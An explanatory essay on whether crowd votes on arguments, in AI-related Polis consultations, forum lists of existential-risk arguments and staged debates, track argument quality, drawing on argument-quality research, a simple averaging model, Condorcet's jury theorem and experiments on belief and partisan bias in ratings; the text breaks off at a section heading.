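# Do crowd ratings of arguments track argument quality in public debates about AI?

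## What crowd ratings of arguments are and what they could track

A crowd rating of an argument is the sum or average of many people's votes on it. Discussion websites sort comments by these ratings, and some public consultations use them to identify the points with the widest support. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), forum readers vote on lists of arguments that AI could destroy humanity, audiences vote before and after staged debates on the same question, and members of the public vote on statements about how governments should use AI. Whether these ratings rank arguments from best to worst depends on why people vote as they do.

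In one small example, 62 people took part in a vote between 24 and 26 March 2026 on what uses of AI they would accept in care, government and everyday public life. They used Polis, a tool on which participants agree or disagree with short statements. On a page that rebuilds the results, *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026), the top statement, with 94% support, is that schools should teach children to question AI's answers as well as how to use it. The second, with 93%, is that people should know when AI helps to make a decision about their benefits, housing or health. The page's Chinese version, *Polis 審議鏡像* (2026), lists 31 votes on the first statement and 30 on the second.

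Those percentages correspond to 29 supporters out of 31 voters and 28 out of 30. Two voters did not support each statement, so the schools statement has a higher percentage only because one more person voted on it. Half of the participants did not vote on the schools statement. The totals show that nearly everyone who voted on each statement supported it. They don't show whether there is a good case for either statement, because neither includes a reason.

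An argument is a claim with at least one reason for or against it, so the Polis statements are claims but not yet arguments. Suppose two participants had each added a reason to the statement about benefits, housing and health. One writes that people should know about the AI because they can appeal a mistake only if they know how the decision was made, and an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her form won't think to ask what data it used. The other writes that people should know because nobody wants to be a number in a machine. Both arguments have the same conclusion, which 93% of the voters already held, and a voter could have approved both just for agreeing with it. But the appeals argument is of higher quality because it gives the claim much more support. Argument quality is how well the reasons support the claim, regardless of how popular the claim is or how pleasing the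 wording is.

The main kinds of rating system differ in what people vote on:

- In a pro/con tree, such as those on the debate site Kialo, people place claims for or against the claim above and rate how strongly each one bears on it.
- On upvote sites, such as Reddit and the discussion forum LessWrong, people push a post or comment up or down, and the total usually affects how prominently it appears.
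- On agree/disagree platforms, such as Polis, people vote on single statements, mostly without reasons.
- At staged debates the audience votes for or against the motion, often once before the speeches and once after.

Even the pro/con tree, the format closest to a vote on reasons, depends on users building it sensibly. In Kialo's discussion *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society Is More Harmful Than Beneficial*, the first three claims on the pro side are benefits of AI, such as taking over routine tasks. Votes on how strongly those claims support the thesis would be hard to interpret.

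A crowd rating also depends on how votes are combined. An argument with 45 votes up and 5 down has the same net score, +40, as one with 400 up and 360 down, although 90% of voters liked the first and only about 53% liked the second. Averages avoid that problem but hide how many people voted. Researchers who build crowd ratings for study usually average the scores. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, for example, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) had ten crowd workers score each argument and took the mean. Such researchers also control who votes, whereas voters on a public site are self-selected.

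### What makes an argument good

Most computational research on argument quality uses a scheme that Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues proposed in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017). They surveyed theories of argument and grouped the qualities they found under three headings: cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Eleven narrower aspects and an overall score bring the total to fifteen dimensions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still compares arguments on the same three headings. The table below gives short definitions, with the narrower aspects written as questions adapted from those that Ng and colleagues wrote for their raters.

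| Dimension | An argument scores high if | Questions for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | its premises (the reasons) are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Are the reasons believable? Do they bear on the claim? Are they enough to draw the conclusion? |
| Effectiveness | it persuades its audience | Does the author seem qualified? Does the argument stir helpful emotions? Is it clear? Does the tone suit the setting? Is the order sensible? |
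| Reasonableness | it helps to settle the issue | Would the audience accept this way of arguing? Does it move the issue towards a resolution? Does it answer the counterarguments? |

Of these, cogency is the closest to quality in the sense of how well the reasons support the claim. The question about counterarguments, which the scheme puts under reasonableness, is also partly about this support, because a reason can look sufficient until someone points out what it leaves out.

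The fuller definitions in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) count an argument as effective if it persuades its target audience of the author's stance or "corroborates agreement" with that stance. An argument can therefore be effective merely by pleasing people who already agreed with it. Enthusiastic votes from these people are almost by definition evidence of quality if quality includes effectiveness, but they may not reflect cogency, since the voters may never have weighed the reasons. Much of the dispute over crowd ratings depends on whether someone counts effectiveness as part of quality or takes quality to mean cogency.

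The word "acceptable" also has two meanings. A single premise is acceptable if it is worthy of belief, which the audience can misjudge, but an argument as a whole is acceptable if the audience does accept it. Small changes of wording can also change the standard. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, rewrote the expert guidelines for students with no training in the field. The experts had to judge whether a premise was worthy of being believed. The students read that the reasons should be individually believable, in the sense that "they could be true", which is a weaker standard because a claim could be true even if nobody has much reason to believe it.

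The two invented arguments about AI decisions show how the scores can differ. The one about appeals does well on cogency because its premises are plausible, relevant to the claim, and nearly sufficient to support it. But it is dry, and the line about being a number in a machine might well persuade more people. Neither argument does well on reasonableness, because neither answers the official's objection that people would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every letter.

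Real raters split in this way. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) print a forum post about a report that Iran might make blogging a capital crime. The writer sides with the censors, arguing that free speech is bad because it would let people challenge the beliefs of "Our Leader". On a scale from one to five, one trained linguist gave the post 4 for cogency but 1 for effectiveness and 1 for reasonableness. Another gave it 4 for cogency and 5 for effectiveness. Lauscher and colleagues point to signs that the writer was being ironic. If so, the post's feeble defence of censorship may be a good attack on it, and a rater has to decide whether to score the defence or the attack.

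The fifteenth dimension, overall quality, has no content of its own. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) describes it as reflecting each rater's own weighting of the other fourteen. An upvote count also reflects voters' own weightings, but voters have not been shown the list of dimensions.

### What tracking would require

Crowd ratings track argument quality if arguments that are better by some standard independent of the crowd tend to get higher ratings. Tracking is a matter of degree, and it concerns the order of several arguments rather than the score of any one of them. Ratings can also track quality in some comparisons but not others. For example, voters might reliably rate the best argument for banning an AI system above the worst argument for banning it, and do the same with arguments against the ban, yet rate every argument on the more popular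 side above every argument on the other. Such ratings would help someone find the best case on each side but would mislead someone trying to decide between the sides.

Ratings and quality may also rise together because of a third factor. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) surveys 83 papers and classifies 30 of them as studying influences on perceived quality other than the argument's own content, structure and style. Length is one of the influences it lists. If careful arguments tend to be long and voters like length, ratings will track quality until people learn that padding an argument raises its rating.

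The standard for testing crowd ratings should come from outside the crowd, but researchers can easily end up using another crowd's judgments by accident. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found that 18 took their labels automatically from existing sources, such as the reactions of a debate site's own users.

Researchers mostly use four outside standards to check ratings. One is planted flaws, where the experimenter deliberately damages an argument, for instance by swapping a relevant reason for an irrelevant one, and checks whether its ratings fall. Knowing exactly what the damage is gives this test a great advantage, but it covers only the flaws that the experimenter thought of and doesn't rank sound arguments.

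Expert scores cover arguments as people actually write them. For the 2017 scheme, three experts rated 320 arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on each dimension. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that the project chose those three from a pool of seven because they had agreed with one another in a pilot. Experts can all overlook the same thing, and choosing raters for their agreement makes that harder to notice. People skilled at judging arguments also may not know the subject, which matters when a premise is a technical claim about AI. Romberg and colleagues go further and hold that there is "no unequivocal ground truth" for argument quality, since several assessments may be valid. That seems right for tone and emotional appeal, but it is less convincing for a premise that is false or irrelevant to the conclusion.

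Researchers can instead count how many people change their minds by asking their views before and after they read an argument. Stephanie Lukin and colleagues did this for a 2017 dataset of 100 social media arguments, with 20 people responding to each. This method doesn't distinguish good reasons from good salesmanship, and it is of little use for readers who already agreed with the argument.

Changes in group totals can also mislead when one side starts with more support. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, staged a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, a win for the sceptics by that measure, according to tallies that a commenter added to von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the Effective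 Altruism Forum copy of the post, pointed out that the larger camp has more people to lose. If two thirds of an audience agree with a motion and 10% of each camp switches sides, agreement falls from 66.6% to 63.3%, even though both sides persuaded the same share of their opponents. A switch of about 9% in each camp would produce the Munk result. The audience also cast the final vote by email because the voting system had failed on the night, so the people counted afterwards may not be the same people.

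Known correct answers are the clearest standard where they exist. A researcher can ask people to rate arguments about a logic puzzle or a question of fact and check whether the highest-rated ones lead to the right answer. But bad arguments sometimes have true conclusions, and many disputes about AI policy, such as whether a government should tell people when software has scored their applications, have no known correct answer.

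### Three questions behind one vote

An upvote could mean that the voter thinks the argument is good, agrees with its conclusion, or wants other people to see it. These judgments often coincide, which is probably why so many sites use only one button, but they can differ. An official who thinks AI notices are a waste of money can still find the argument about appeals a good one, and a campaigner for those notices can find the line about being a number in a machine weak. A minister's bad argument may deserve a place at the top of the page if it is about to become policy and people need the chance to answer it, while a sound argument that everyone has already read many times can safely appear lower down.

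A LessWrong comment, *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, complains that many people upvote only what they agree with, which gives an advantage to arguments for what readers already believe. It describes a proposal to have one vote for approval, which would affect sorting, and another for agreement. In principle, this would remove agreement from the main score, but an approval vote could still mean either that a comment is well reasoned or that it is worth other people's time.

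Asking about the argument directly does not fully solve the problem either. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list that the research group AI Impacts posted on LessWrong, invited readers to vote on each argument under the question "do you find this argument compelling?" One reader was surprised that the argument from expert opinion ranked lowest, because it seemed obviously good to them. The replies gave different reasons for marking it down. One person thought AI experts had a poor record of prediction. Another accepted that the experts' views were evidence but said they didn't help a researcher find a solution. A third saw it as an argument only for people who know little about the topic. Only the first objection is about how well the reason supports the claim.

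Another reader wanted to replace "compelling" with a number by asking how likely you would think an existential catastrophe from AI was if this were the only argument you had seen. This reader had also considered asking how much each argument should multiply the odds, but decided against it because the ten arguments are not independent. AI Impacts itself notes that they often share evidence or describe the same route to disaster. How much an argument should move someone therefore depends on which of the others they have already taken into account, so two careful people could score the same argument differently without either misjudging it.

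## What averaging ratings can and cannot remove, in theory

A simple model helps to show which distortions disappear when many people rate the same argument. It treats each person's rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = quality + belief effect + order effect + herding + noise

Quality is a property of the argument, so it is the same for every rater. The belief effect raises a rating when the rater already agrees with the conclusion and lowers it when she disagrees. The order effect comes from the argument's place in the list, and herding is the influence of votes already displayed. Noise is anything specific to one rater on one occasion, such as a misread sentence.

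Averaging reduces noise because some raters err upwards and others downwards, so their errors partly cancel. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 2 points, and raters' errors are unrelated, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 2 divided by the square root of the number of raters. This is 0.4 points with 25 raters, 0.2 with 100 and 0.02 with 10,000.

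Averaging does not remove an error that every rater shares. If the top place in a list adds 0.3 points to everyone's rating of an argument, the average of 10,000 ratings is still 0.3 points too high. A site could give every argument the same benefit in the long run by showing them to each visitor in a different random order.

Herding is harder to average out, because a few early votes can push all the later ones the same way. Even if the errors of any two raters have a correlation of only 0.05, the average of a thousand ratings is about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones, and adding more raters barely helps. A second run of the same vote might also go wrong in a different direction. A later section covers experiments on how unstable popularity rankings are.

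### A bad argument on the popular side

The belief effect pushes the two camps' ratings in opposite directions, so it cancels out in the average if the camps are equally large. Otherwise, part of it remains however many people vote.

Suppose a good argument gains 0.5 points for its quality and a bad one loses 0.5, while raters add 1.5 points if they agree with the conclusion and subtract 1.5 if they disagree. Agreement then shifts a rating by 3 points and quality shifts it by 1. This 3 to 1 ratio comes from an experiment described in the next section.

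Suppose a crowd splits 70 to 30 on the issue, with no effects from order, herding or noise. The majority rate a bad argument for their own side at −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0, and the minority rate it at −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0. The argument averages (0.7 × 1.0) − (0.3 × 2.0) = +0.1. A good argument for the minority side gets +2.0 from the minority and −1.0 from the majority, which averages (0.3 × 2.0) − (0.7 × 1.0) = −0.1, so it ranks below the bad argument.

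| Argument | Rating by the 70% | Rating by the 30% | Crowd average | Average with equal weight for each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, majority side | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Bad, majority side | +1.0 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Good, minority side | −1.0 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Bad, minority side | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

To find where the order flips, let p be the majority's share of the crowd. On average, the belief effect adds 1.5p − 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5(2p − 1), to the rating of each argument on the majority side and subtracts the same amount from each argument on the minority side. The bad majority argument therefore averages −0.5 + 1.5(2p − 1), and the good minority argument averages 0.5 − 1.5(2p − 1). These are equal when 1.5(2p − 1) = 0.5, which gives p = 2/3, so the bad argument averages higher than the good one only when the majority exceeds two thirds of the crowd.

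How large a majority it takes to put a bad argument ahead of a good one depends on how strongly raters' beliefs affect their ratings compared with quality. If agreement matters k times as much as quality, the bad argument moves ahead when the share of raters who agree with it exceeds ½(1 + 1/k), which is 75% when k is 2 and 55% when k is 10. When k is 1 or less, no majority is large enough.

Adding raters makes the wrong ranking more consistent. If we restore the 2-point noise, assume it follows a bell curve, and keep the crowd at exactly 70 to 30, the bad majority argument gets a higher average rating than the good minority one about 59% of the time with 10 raters, 76% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Someone who saw the same ranking repeatedly might reasonably, but wrongly, take that as a sign of its accuracy.

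Public votes on AI can be far more lopsided than 70 to 30. The Polis statement about benefits, housing and health, for example, had 93% support. In a crowd that lopsided, the model predicts an average rating of about +0.8 for a bad argument in favor of telling people about the AI, and about −0.8 for a good argument against it. The line about being a number in a machine would be rated far higher than the official's objection about unread notices, even if the objection were the better argument.

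Arguments on the same side keep their order, because they all get the same adjustment. In the table, the good argument scores a full point higher than the bad one on both sides.

Sites that offer only an up and a down button may lose some of this. If everyone in the example pressed up for a positive rating and down for a negative one, the good and bad arguments on the majority side would both get 70% upvotes. Noise helps separate them, because a lukewarm supporter is more likely than a keen one to press the wrong button. With the 2-point noise, the good argument would get about 68% upvotes and the bad one about 53%.

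Giving both camps equal weight also restores the right order between the sides. The site averages the ratings within each camp, then averages the two results. The +1.5 and −1.5 cancel, leaving only quality, as the last column of the table shows. Bridging scores, covered in a later section, use a related idea and give more credit for approval from people who usually disagree.

Giving the two camps equal weight makes the average noisier when one camp is small. If 95 of 100 raters are in one camp, the other five determine half of the result, and the weighted average is about as noisy as one from 19 raters. Equal weighting also cancels the belief effect only if that effect is the same size in both camps. Suppose that it is 2.0 points in the majority and 0.8 in the minority. The bad majority argument then gets +1.5 from its supporters and −1.3 from its opponents, a midpoint of +0.1, while the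 good minority argument gets −0.1. These are the same misleading scores as without the weighting.

The model also assumes that agreement adds as many points to a good argument as to a bad one. Some evidence supports this. In a study of whether memory explains the belief effect, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) had 112 Americans rate arguments on political topics, and found no sign that the belief effect differed between good arguments and inconsistent ones. Agreement mattered less than in the 3 to 1 example. Ratings were 1.2 points higher at the strongest agreement than at the strongest disagreement, and 0.68 points higher for good arguments than for inconsistent ones. If everyone held one of the two extreme views, the tipping point would be a majority of about 78%.

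Other influences on ratings seem to multiply rather than add. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports an experiment in which 97 school students read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. Dave read about the evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Fifty experiments raised the rating more when the source was *Science*, which makes sense because the number of experiments hardly matters if they were made up. A model for a site where voters can see who wrote each argument would probably need a term for this interaction. Averaging would still preserve the order of arguments within each side as long as both camps gave the better argument the higher rating.

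### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large crowds is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

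The theorem applies only when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Which argument gives its claim more support is such a question, at least when the difference is clear. The theorem doesn't apply to upvotes that express only which argument people like better, because that question has no correct answer independent of the vote.

The 70/30 crowd fails the condition on competence when it compares the bad majority argument with the good minority one. Everyone in the majority rates the bad argument +1.0 and the good one −1.0, so 70% of the voters are wrong. In a straight vote between the two, the bad argument would win with any majority above half. With averaging, it wins only when the majority exceeds two thirds, because averages also reflect how strongly people feel, and the minority feel more strongly about this pair.

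Independence also requires more than a secret ballot, which stops voters from copying one another but doesn't stop their errors from coinciding if they have read the same news reports or learnt to think about the subject in the same way. Suppose everyone has read the same misleading report. Once you take that into account, knowing one person's vote may not help you predict another's, so the votes are independent in that sense, but each voter is now more likely to be wrong than right. Across all questions, including those on which the news was accurate, the same people may be right more often than not, but their votes are no longer independent because their errors cluster on the questions where the news was misleading. Dietrich (2008) argues that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies assuming both that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

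In a later version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, shared evidence sometimes misleads people. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a limit. If the evidence leads most people to the right answer on 80% of questions and to the wrong answer on the rest, even an enormous crowd will be right only 80% of the time.

The belief effect limits ratings in a similar way. Pairing each good argument in the table with each bad one gives four pairs. The 70/30 crowd orders three of them correctly and one incorrectly, and adding a million raters with the same split of opinion would not improve that result.

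### When it is reasonable to mark down an unwelcome argument

The belief effect need not be a mistake by the individual rater. The blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives an everyday example. If a friend near Berkeley says she saw a coyote, the writer believes her, because coyotes live in the hills there. If she says a polar bear walked past her house, he assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating, because the claim is so surprising.

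Bayesian accounts of argument make this idea precise by treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them by Bayes' theorem. The odds on a claim after hearing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Hahn and colleagues, building on earlier work of this kind by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, use the likelihood ratio to measure how informative the evidence is.

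A belief effect can appear even when two people agree on that ratio. Suppose both think an argument triples the odds of its conclusion. Someone who was already 90% sure of the conclusion ends up about 96% sure, while someone who gave it a 10% chance ends up at 25%. If a site asks whether they find the argument convincing and they answer with how convinced they now are, they will rate it very differently even though they agree about the argument.

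The stronger defence is that a conclusion can be evidence about the argument for it. Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, that sound arguments always have true conclusions, and that flawed ones are equally likely to support either side. Before checking the reasoning, a reader who is 90% sure of the conclusion should give the argument a 64% chance of being sound (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.5). A reader who gives the conclusion a 10% chance should say 17%, so the two can disagree about the argument even though both have reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs.

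The size of the belief effect this justifies depends on how much the readers can check for themselves. Suppose both study the argument and find evidence that is nine times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed. Their estimates rise to 94% and 64%, so the gap between them shrinks from 47 points to 30. A complete check would eliminate the gap. A voter who can't assess a technical premise about AI therefore has a better reason to rely on her prior opinion (her prior, for short) than one who is looking at a plain contradiction.

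The defence also requires that sound arguments reliably point to the truth. Many policy questions have good arguments on both sides, so a reader learns less about an argument's quality from the side it supports. If sound arguments pointed to the right conclusion only 60% of the time, the two readers' estimates before checking would be 54% and 46%. This seems to me the defence's main weakness in public debates, where people tend to disagree most about questions of this kind.

 

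*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. In one of the paper's models, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks that most experts probably believe it doesn't. Bob holds the reverse views. Each suspects that researchers' opinions can distort their findings. Both then read two studies, one for deterrence and one against. Alice has grounds to dismiss the study against deterrence as biased, and Bob has grounds to dismiss the other. With the paper's figures, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

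This works only because Alice and Bob disagree about something besides deterrence that affects what the studies report, in this case what the experts believe. Jern and colleagues prove that if two people agree on how the evidence depends on the claim and differ only in their prior opinion of it, the same evidence must move them in the same direction. They claim only that reasoning like Alice and Bob's could explain some results of real experiments, not that the participants reasoned this way.

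A further limit, which Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, is that on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict is irrational whatever their background beliefs. If Alice knows that reading more studies will make her more confident in deterrence, she should be more confident already. But this objection does not apply to every effect of belief, because a reader can expect to give low ratings to the other side's arguments without expecting to become more confident in her own side.

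Even if every voter reasons perfectly, the total can be a poor measure of an argument's quality, because it counts the voters' shared prior again in every vote. Suppose that ten people start with odds of 3 to 1 that an argument is sound, all because they have read the same article in favour of its conclusion. Each then checks the argument independently and finds something twice as likely in a flawed argument as in a sound one. That lowers each person's odds to 3 to 2, so all ten still vote the argument up, and the total doesn't show that every check counted against it. Combining the evidence correctly means counting the article once and each of the ten checks separately, which gives odds of 3 to 1,024, or about a 0.3% chance that the argument is sound.

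Using the ratings to decide which side is right is also circular. The crowd's opinion of the conclusion already influences the ratings, so a high total partly reflects that opinion and is not separate evidence for it.

### Judging other people's arguments

A more hopeful view of raters comes from the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in 2011. They hold that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. On this theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but more objective and demanding when they judge other people's.

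In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier illustrates the difference with a couple choosing a flat. Martin argues for Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, and leaves Sarah to point out that hers would be longer. He has little reason to anticipate every objection when she can tell him which ones matter to her. Sarah needs to reject weak arguments but accept strong ones, or she would gain nothing by listening.

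Some of the evidence comes from a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone say the ball costs 10 cents, when the answer is 5. After reading an argument for the right answer, people who were confident in the wrong one are as likely to change their minds as people who were unsure. In group discussions, a single person with the right answer nearly always persuades the rest. But puzzles like this have a proof that anyone can check, which arguments about AI policy usually lack.

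The theory predicts that both camps can tell good arguments from bad ones, which is necessary for crowd ratings to rank the arguments within each side by quality. It also predicts that mixed crowds will rate arguments more accurately than like-minded ones, because people examine arguments most carefully when they disagree with the conclusion.

Mercier's account does not predict that the belief effect will disappear. Sarah may accept that Martin's shorter commute is a point in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer Soho. If she can't discuss her objections with him, she may think of several, hear no reply to them, and become more confident that she was right. Voters on a rating site often can't get replies to their objections either. Mercier expects discussion to work better because the other person can answer. He leaves open whether people's prior beliefs also bias their first assessment of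 an argument.

If people are more demanding of arguments they disagree with, quality should affect opponents' ratings more than supporters' ratings. Opponents would then be the best judges of how an argument compares with others on the same side. The experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues found no such difference, but its participants read each argument alone and had nobody to argue with.

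## Experiments on people rating arguments they agree or disagree with

The 3 to 1 ratio in the worked example comes from a 2025 paper in *Cognition* by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* covers three experiments on how people rate short arguments about American politics.

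The arguments concerned ten disputed claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and each participant saw arguments about eight of them. The good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation. Examples in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) include the statistic that the rate of gun homicide in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries, and an explanation of how emissions from homes, cars and factories warm the planet. The bad arguments restated the claim in other words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 people compared good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones looked better.

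In the first experiment, participants said how true they thought each claim was and then rated an argument about it. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was about three times as large. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspected that asking for opinions first might have led people to think their opinions were supposed to count. In the second experiment, half the participants therefore rated the arguments before giving their opinions. The order made no apparent difference, and the main results were the same as in the first experiment.

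The ratio compares the largest effect of belief with the largest effect of quality, so it describes people at opposite ends of the belief scale. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for smaller differences in belief. In it, 152 Americans rated their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale and the quality of one argument about it on a six-point scale. Each step of belief changed the quality rating by about 0.325 points, or 1.95 points across the whole scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points more than arguments that contradicted themselves, and 1.45 more than arguments that relied on an authority. The effect of belief across the whole scale was therefore about 2.5 times the effect of a contradiction, but only about 1.3 times the effect of a bare appeal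 to authority.

The table uses these figures and the model from the previous section to calculate the majority needed for a flawed argument on the popular side to get a higher average rating than a good argument on the other side. It assumes everyone in both camps is equally far from the middle of the belief scale. The majority needed depends a lot on how strong people's opinions are.

| Distance of each camp from the middle | Belief effect between camps | Majority needed if the flaw is a contradiction | Majority needed if the flaw is an appeal to authority |
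|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.65 points | No majority is enough | No majority is enough |
| Two steps | 1.30 points | 80% | No majority is enough |
| Three steps (the extremes) | 1.95 points | 70% | 87% |

A crowd with mild opinions would rank these arguments correctly even if most of its members were on one side. The rankings can go wrong when people on both sides feel sure of their views, though even then they are less likely to miss an obvious flaw than a subtle one.

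### The same sentences with two endings

The third experiment in the *Cognition* paper had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half of its bad arguments appealed to authority and the other half contradicted themselves. One self-contradictory argument from the 2024 follow-up begins with the claims that abortions protect lives and that women who can't get one often have worse health later. The next claim is that abortion promotes the idea that lives are "disposable when inconvenient". The argument then returns to women's bodily autonomy and ends with the conclusion that abortion should be legal.

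For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the contradictory argument used nearly the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave a higher rating to the version that matched their own politics.

Hedrih takes this as confirmation that prior beliefs, not the arguments, drove the ratings. The result does rule out the possibility that the arguments for one side were better written. But readers may still have been weighing the evidence. Someone who believes the claims about women's health and doubts the one about disposable lives will think that the same sentences make a better case for legal abortion than for a ban, and the Bayesian defence allows for some of that. In either case, on a website that averages ratings, the version with the more popular conclusion would get the higher score.

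Participants also preferred the contradictory arguments to those based on authority, by 0.66 points in the 2024 experiment. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that this surprised the researchers, since the contradictory arguments made little sense on a careful reading. The researchers speculate that readers overlooked the contradiction because the evidence around it was strong. The preference is partly defensible, though, because a contradictory argument contains at least some evidence, whereas the authority argument about abortion rested mainly on then-President Joe Biden's support for abortion rights.

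The belief effect also appears on topics outside American debates. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on immigration and asylum with 840 adults in the United Kingdom. People favourable to immigrants gave higher ratings to the pro-immigrant arguments, and people opposed gave higher ratings to the arguments against, although both groups read the same texts.

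### Reasons from the other party

The preprint *The partisan penalty* reports four studies in which a total of 4,406 participants rated the quality of reasons for or against political statements they had endorsed or rejected. In the first three studies, participants gave lower ratings to reasons from supporters of the other party, even when those supporters took the same position as the participant. This also held for participants who only leaned towards a party.

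The content of the reasons might explain that result. A belief effect can't, because the rater already agreed with the conclusion. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both want officials to tell people when software has scored their benefit applications. The Democrat might argue that the software could discriminate, and the Republican that government should not hide how it uses its power. Each might find the other's reason weak because it appeals to a value they care less about.

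The fourth study tested the effect of party labels separately. The researchers attributed the same reason to a member of one party or the other, and the ratings reversed when they swapped the labels. A site that shows who wrote an argument, or lets readers guess from a username, could therefore add a partisan effect to the belief effect. Hiding the author's name would address only the partisan effect.

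In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Montez and Harwood likewise found that participants rated messages from their own political group as stronger than those from the other group. Participants with more intellectual humility, meaning greater recognition that their beliefs might be wrong, were no less inclined to favour their own group.

### How people find fault with unwelcome arguments

The usual explanation for the belief effect is that people look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this idea into a model with testable steps, in which reading an argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If the conclusion agrees with what the reader already thinks, she stops and gives her rating. If it doesn't, she searches her memory for ways to undermine the argument, and what she finds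 lowers the rating.

To test this, Edwards and Smith asked University of Michigan students for their opinions on a range of issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated 14 arguments, one for each side of seven issues. Each argument gave a one-sentence reason for its conclusion. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the opposing argument was that an executed person can't commit another crime. The students were told to judge only "the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise" and not whether the conclusion was true.

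On five of the seven issues, students rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with. On the same issues, they also spent significantly longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. In a second task, students had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about each of several conclusions, and those who disagreed with a conclusion came up with more points against it. On most of the five issues, students also produced more thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with than about one they agreed with. This helps to distinguish the model from a simpler account, on which people on each side just remember different facts. Under that account, students should have produced about the same number of thoughts about both kinds of conclusion.

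Some of the extra objections were the same point in different words. One student who objected to a ban on adoption by gay couples wrote that these couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, then listed separately that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. Edwards and Smith suggest that people may judge how well they have refuted an argument partly by how many objections they have listed.

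Readers may also think of supporting facts when they read an argument they agree with, which could make it seem more complete than it is. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this with a surprise memory test after the ratings. If readers had been filling in arguments this way, they should have wrongly remembered reading supporting statements that weren't there. Beliefs did not consistently have this effect on memory, and seemed to influence it only when the memory task was difficult.

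The extra scrutiny improves crowd ratings only if it helps opponents tell good arguments from bad ones, as Mercier's theory suggests it should. Edwards and Smith's results can't show whether it does, because they deliberately made all their arguments moderately strong. The experiments at University College London varied argument quality and mostly found that it affected people's ratings by the same amount whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. But when Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, reduced ratings to two categories and reanalysed them, they found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. They suspect that the two methods of analysis give different results because they make different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related. An up or down vote also has only two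 categories, so results from a six-point scale may not carry over to it.

### Whether reflective people do better

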